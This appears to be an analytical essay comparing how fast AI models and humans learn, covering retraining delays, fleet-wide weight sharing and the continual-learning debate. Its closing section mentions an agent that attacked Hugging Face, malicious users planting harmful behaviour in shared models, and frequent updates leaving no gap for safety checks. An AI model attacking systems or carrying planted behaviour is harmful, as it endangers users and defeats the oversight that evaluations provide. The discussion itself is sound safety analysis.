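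Clubic quotes Vercel as saying that six in ten teams that changed models also changed developers. A team whose corrections help OpenAI train a better model won't benefit if it has since moved to Claude, though other OpenAI customers will. Open-weight models handled 56% of the gateway's tokens in August, up from 13% in April, so even an improvement to every Claude, GPT and Gemini model would have reached less than half of the traffic.

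Low spread can cancel out a short delay. On 17 November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol's newest data was 169 days old and GPT-5's was 778. If 90% of a company's requests had gone to Sol and 10% to GPT-5, the average age across all its requests would have been

0.9 × 169 + 0.1 × 778 ≈ 230 days.

Moving the last tenth of its requests to Sol would have reduced the average by 61 days, which is longer than the release lag of Opus 5.

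The next table compares the main cases on delay, volume and spread. Some delays are for general knowledge and others are for user data, so the two kinds are not directly comparable. The figure for DeepSeek's spread comes from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), which reports that DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, after the release of V4.

| Case | Delay | Volume of user data per cycle | Spread |
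|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | 21 months on average (knowledge) | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Unknown (user feedback) | Unknown | GPT-4o users in ChatGPT, within two days |
| DeepSeek V3 to V4 | About 14 months on average (knowledge) | Unknown | 17% of gateway tokens in May 2026, for all DeepSeek models |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra | 6 to 7 months on average (knowledge) | Unknown | Under 27% of OpenAI's gateway tokens in the first two weeks |
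| Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 | 74 days on average (knowledge) | Unknown | 3.7% of gateway spending in the first 12 days |
| Vicuna | At most 4 months at release (user data) | 70,000 conversations | Unknown |
| Cursor's Composer | Hours at best (user data) | Billions of tokens | Composer users only |

Models that learn from a narrow range of work or reach a limited group of users have the shortest delays. Composer learns from programming sessions in one company's product, and its improvements are limited to that product. GPT-4o's update shows that a developer can reach a huge number of users almost immediately once it has a new checkpoint, but the age of the feedback used for that checkpoint is unknown.

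The volume column has only two figures, in different units. Vicuna's 70,000 conversations could range from short questions to long working sessions, while Cursor's billions of tokens include the code its agent read as well as what users did with the results. Neither figure measures how many different lessons the data contained. If an agent makes the same mistake in a thousand sessions, those sessions add a lot of tokens but may teach the next model little more than the first few did.

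## Whether a fleet retrained every few months learns slowly or quickly

Much of the disagreement about how fast AI models learn comes from what people compare them with. Those who think models learn slowly usually compare one copy with one employee, while those who think they learn quickly compare the whole fleet with a group of people. Two hundred days is a long time for one person to keep making a mistake after somebody has pointed it out, but a short time for a whole profession to change its habits.

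The argument is mostly about continual learning, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skill while working. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes a growing sense that this is one of the largest gaps between humans and AI.

### One copy compared with one employee

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that learning is slow after spending more than a hundred hours on language-model tools for his show. He wanted them to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the results five out of ten. He was more bothered that the results didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about his taste and his audience, but with a model he could only keep rewriting the prompt.

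Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who have never played. Each student tries once, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next one. Patel thinks no instructions, however good, would let a later student play well on the first try.

Models learn within a session. Patel found that after he had rewritten several bad paragraphs, the model could then make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Summaries preserve some of this learning, but Claude Code often undid an improvement he had worked out with it because the summary left out the reason for the change.

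Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed that AI's lack of this ability is a major obstacle, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

Patel is right about a single copy between releases, since its weights don't change. But users are stuck with a model's abilities only until the next version. DeepSeek made V4-Flash much better at agent tasks in 98 days through post-training alone. The question is how well occasional corrections from the developer can replace the daily corrections an employee gets.

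Correcting a mistake through retraining takes at least four weeks, even for GPT-6 Astra. Until then, every copy of the model can make the same mistake, whereas one employee's bad habit affects only that person's work.

Retraining one shared model can also easily lose local detail. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody will build a training programme for every small task in every laboratory. If two laboratories want the same dot classified differently, one set of weights can satisfy both only if the prompt identifies the laboratory.

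Retraining can also make a model suddenly worse at something it used to do well, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update it withdrew. This rarely happens to an employee who learns a new method. Because all copies of the model change together, the fault reaches everyone using the new version.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts much of this but disputes how deep the difference is. In a reply below Patel's essay, he suggests that people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he calls these differences of degree. He thinks simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting tasks, although nobody had turned that into an easy-to-use feature.

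### Copies that share what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, starts from the fleet. People can't copy the connections in one brain into another, so they have to teach by explanation and imitation, which is slow. Digital models can run as identical copies on many machines. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, argued that thousands of copies can study different data and share what they have learned by averaging their weight changes:

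new weight = old weight + (sum of the changes the copies propose) / (number of copies)

Suppose three identical copies of a model train on different documents and compute changes of +0.06, +0.02 and −0.02 to a weight that starts at 1.00. The average change is +0.02, so all three copies set the weight to 1.02 and remain identical. Each has learned something from documents that only the others processed. In *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton says this makes such models "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

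This describes training well, since developers split a pretraining run across thousands of chips in much this way, which is how one model can train on trillions of tokens in three months. But the copies that customers use don't calculate weight changes or send them to each other. The developer can pool what those copies learn only by keeping records of their work, selecting some and training on them.

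Most of the loss comes from excluded sessions, poor selection and delay, not from sending text instead of weight changes. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton as saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits, far more than any conversation contains. But a copy works out its weight change from the session and its existing weights, so a developer that has both can work out the same change later. A saved session can therefore, in principle, pass on everything that sharing the weight change would.

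Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. If one copy in a thousand contributes a change of +0.06 and the others contribute none, the average change is only +0.00006. The developer can repeat the example many times, but only after someone notices that it matters.

Cursor's Composer, with its five-hour updates, comes closest to Hinton's description among products in use. Even there, the lessons pass through central training.

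A different approach would be to let each customer's copy change its own weights and then combine the results. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel acknowledged that this may be technically harder than updating one user's weights, but he expects developers to solve the problem. Merging open models causes interference, which suggests why this approach is hard.

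### Whether models need to learn on the job

Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report* on open models, thinks Patel set the wrong goal. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he compares AI development to aviation, where engineers stopped trying to build a bird and built the 737. He expects language-model systems to learn continually, though not in the way humans do. He writes that models already pick up context quickly and that ChatGPT's memory had become much more useful to him. He expects further scaling to produce something people can't distinguish from human learning. He also doubts that AI has to replace an employee outright to be valuable.

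Lambert and Patel are partly answering different questions. A model could keep improving quickly with every release, as Lambert expects, and still be a poor substitute for an editor who has worked on one show for years. ChatGPT's memory narrows that gap, but only for one user at a time.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a position close to Lambert's in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei*. He argued that broad training plus learning within the context might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and would provide most of what is needed even if they fall short. He reasoned that training gives a model wider knowledge than any person has, and that a context of a million tokens can hold what would take a person days or weeks to read. He added that Anthropic was also working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it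 within a year or two.

His best evidence came from programming. He said that users of Claude Code seldom complain that the model hasn't spent a year at their company. A new programmer might need six months to understand a large body of code, while the model reads it into its context. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code itself records what earlier workers learned, and few other jobs have such a record.

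The two men therefore disagree mainly about how much of a job can be written down. A person reading 250 words a minute would read a million words in about 67 hours, or eight working days, and more than 15 million in six months of full-time reading. Longer contexts could hold that much. Epoch AI describes them as one possible route to continual learning and says context lengths are growing 30-fold a year. Patel's figures show slower growth, from 2,000 tokens in 2020 to 128,000 in 2023, or about fourfold a year, and little change in the two years or so after that.

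Amodei regards this as an engineering problem, because the servers have to store data about everything in the context. DeepSeek reduced the memory needed with V4, which supports his view. But a larger context doesn't help with things that nobody recorded. For example, an editor may know from experience that a pause is too long but never have written down a rule.

### A changed software library

Suppose the developers of a software library rename a function on 1 February 2026. A programmer runs her old code, sees an error, reads the documentation and updates her code. This takes her ten minutes, and she remembers the new name the next day.

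New information takes much longer to reach Claude's weights. The change came just after the January cutoff that several Claude models share. Opus 5, the first model with a later stated cutoff, came out 173 days after the change.

In practice the delay does little harm. An agent that can run code gets the same error as the programmer and can look up the documentation, perhaps in under a minute. The next copy has to do this again unless someone adds the new name to the project's instructions. Most of this repeated work ends when a new model has learned the change, because every copy of that model can use the new name, including copies whose users have never heard of the library.

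Even after a new release, a model may be able to describe the change and still write the old name, because it was trained on years of web pages that use the old name and only a few months of pages that use the new one. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark that tests whether a system does more than memorise new information, for example by giving up outdated beliefs and combining new facts with earlier ones. For the library, the developer could add programming exercises that run only with the new name.

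For changes like this, batch training is slow, but search makes up for most of the delay because the answer is short, public and easy to check.

### A skill that takes years

Suppose a video editor needs to edit 1,000 interviews to become excellent. At five a week, that takes her just under four years. Nobody can write this skill down as a page of instructions, so search is of little use to a model that lacks it.

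A fleet could still learn faster than she does, even if it learns much less from each interview. One reader makes this argument below *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. The reader treats the whole operation as the learner, with AI agents finding out where they fail, building practice tasks and training the next model. Such a system might need 1,000 times as much data as a person but have tens of thousands of copies collecting it. The time it needs is roughly

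days = examples needed / (examples per day × usable share) + days to train and release

If the fleet needs 1,000 times as much data as the editor, it needs a million edited interviews. Suppose its copies edit 10,000 a day, which takes 100 days, and training and release take another 100.

| Share of edits with usable feedback | Time to collect a million | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 days | 200 days |
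| 10% | 1,000 days | 3 years |
| 1% | 10,000 days | nearly 28 years |

The fleet learns faster than the editor if at least 8% of its edits produce something it can learn from, and more slowly otherwise. All these numbers are invented, and the 1,000-fold disadvantage is only the reader's example, but they show why the fleet's size alone doesn't determine which learns faster. Private work, missing feedback and unreliable ratings all reduce the share of edits it can learn from.

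Greenblatt's reply suggests that a lot depends on how much a model learns from each example. He estimates that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10^23 operations and that a coming generation of training runs will use 10^27, more than 3,000 times as many. He argues that if AI could learn as efficiently as the best people with the same computation, existing resources would already produce vastly superhuman systems. They don't, so current methods must learn less from each example or need more computation to learn as much.

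Some of the editor's skill is also specific to one show, such as knowing which of the host's digressions his audience enjoys. That show may produce 50 interviews a year, and edits from other shows don't reveal what this host likes, so the fleet's size doesn't help. A private version of the model could learn from the show's own edits, but Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its chips efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 sequences at once. One person running a private set of weights might pay over 100 times as much for the same computation. A small adapter on shared weights could avoid much of this cost if it could hold what the model had learned.

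Some skills allow few parallel attempts. The reader who described the collective learner gave the example of winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies of a model into 1,000 different wars. Running a company for ten years has a similar problem.

The fleet is therefore likely to learn general skills quickly when copies can practise them often and a program or a good judge can score the results. It learns skills slowly when the feedback is rare, private or specific to one place. Many jobs need both kinds of skill, so a model can become better than most editors at cutting interviews in general and still not cut them the way Patel wants.

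### Whether the cycles build on each other

If each model helps to build the next, the cycles could get shorter. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that coding models were giving a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20%, up from maybe 5% six months earlier. He called this a snowball and expected the speed-up to keep growing. This was a rough estimate from the head of a company that sells coding models, though he is also well placed to see the effect.

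A gain of that size would barely show in release dates. Work that takes 84 days without AI takes 80 with a 5% speed-up and 70 to 73 with a speed-up of 15 to 20%. The larger speed-up therefore saves only seven to ten more days, while the gaps between Anthropic's new best models in 2026 ranged from 12 to 84 days. A company might also use the saved time to improve each release instead of releasing it sooner. The lack of a clear trend in those gaps is therefore only weak evidence against compounding.

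Patel objected that one company should pull ahead if better coding models gave their makers a growing advantage, yet the leading companies keep changing places. Amodei answered that a 5% speed-up was too small to matter and that several companies had coding models. Patel also cited a 2025 study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. That study is good evidence against trusting people's impressions of their own productivity, including those of Anthropic's staff, but it tested tools that predate the improvement Amodei described.

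By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, but that doesn't mean the work was getting done 26% faster. Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law, which describes how the slow parts of a process limit the whole. If AI takes over 26% of a project's working time and finishes that part instantly, the project becomes 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI halves the time that part takes, the project becomes about 1.15 times as fast. People still have to do the rest, and training runs and safety tests take time whether people or AI plan them.

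Most of the acceleration in scores that Epoch AI measured up to the end of 2025 must have had causes other than compounding, though it looks like compounding. By Amodei's estimate, AI was adding only about 5% in the middle of that year.

Experience from users could also compound because a better model attracts more users, whose work provides training data for an even better model. In a December 2025 essay, Patel doubted that this would let one company pull far ahead of its competitors. He expected diminishing returns, since the first 1,000 AI consultants would learn a great deal but the millionth might learn little that the others hadn't. He also pointed out that earlier advantages of this kind, such as data from chat users, had not stopped competitors from catching up.

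By August 2026 he was predicting that "the returns to being ahead will accelerate" once deployment becomes part of training. This is compatible with his earlier position if being ahead gives a real advantage but rivals can copy the method, though his emphasis had clearly changed.

OpenAI, with its huge number of ChatGPT users, held the top score on Epoch's index for most of the time up to November 2025, a steadier lead than Patel's description suggests. But OpenAI also started first and spent heavily, so its lead doesn't show that user data was responsible.

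The case for diminishing returns is weaker for rare problems. Suppose a dangerous interaction between two programs occurs once in a million sessions. A person who handles 10,000 sessions in a career has a 1% chance of seeing it. In a fleet that handles 100 million sessions a day, it would occur about 100 times a day. The millionth copy may therefore add something important, if the developer can find those 100 sessions among the rest.

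### What this means for danger

In 2025, Patel doubted that AI would transform the economy within a few years, because models couldn't learn continually on the job. He still thought AI could become dangerous soon, calling a misaligned superintelligence by 2028 "a totally plausible outcome". He also thought AI might change very suddenly once it could learn from all its jobs at once.

Fixed weights do provide some protection. A model that fails at a certain kind of cyberattack in March won't have practised it in the background by April, so a test of its weights remains informative for as long as the model is in use. Developers also have a clear stopping point, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) warns in its abstract that many existing techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static base model and don't suit models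 that keep changing.

A model's abilities can still change while its weights are fixed, because customers can give it new tools, documents and instructions, and it can learn within a long session. It may also be dangerous from the start. The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need months of experience at work to do so.

The protection also ends with the next release. Fable 5.1 could not learn anything through its weights in the 69 days before Fable 5.2 came out. Fable 5.2 then scored more than twice as high on a test of paid freelance work, by Anthropic's figures. A person who becomes much better at a job has to teach colleagues one by one, whereas a new model brings the improvement to every customer who switches, and many do so within weeks. If the new skill is dangerous, it may be widely used soon after its first public use.

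Release dates can also make a skill look newer than it is. According to Patel, Anthropic had used Mythos internally since February 2026 but offered it to the public only in June. During those four months, most outsiders could neither use nor examine its abilities. He expects continual learning to pressure developers to shorten such gaps, because a model that learns mainly from use falls behind while it is unreleased.

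Faster updates would weaken the protection further. Patel points out that if developers pool lessons from many users, a malicious user could try to plant harmful behaviour in the shared model. Developers who update in batches at least have time to filter the data and test the result. Daily updates would leave no clear moment between training and deployment for a safety check, so Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections of the companies instead.

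That change could come gradually. In a comment below Patel's 2025 essay, a co-writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, describes developers adding a fine-tuning run every week and eventually every day, with more and more data from real work. Cursor's five-hour cycle for one coding product is already faster. By the time a week-long safety test finished, Cursor could have moved more than thirty checkpoints past the one tested.
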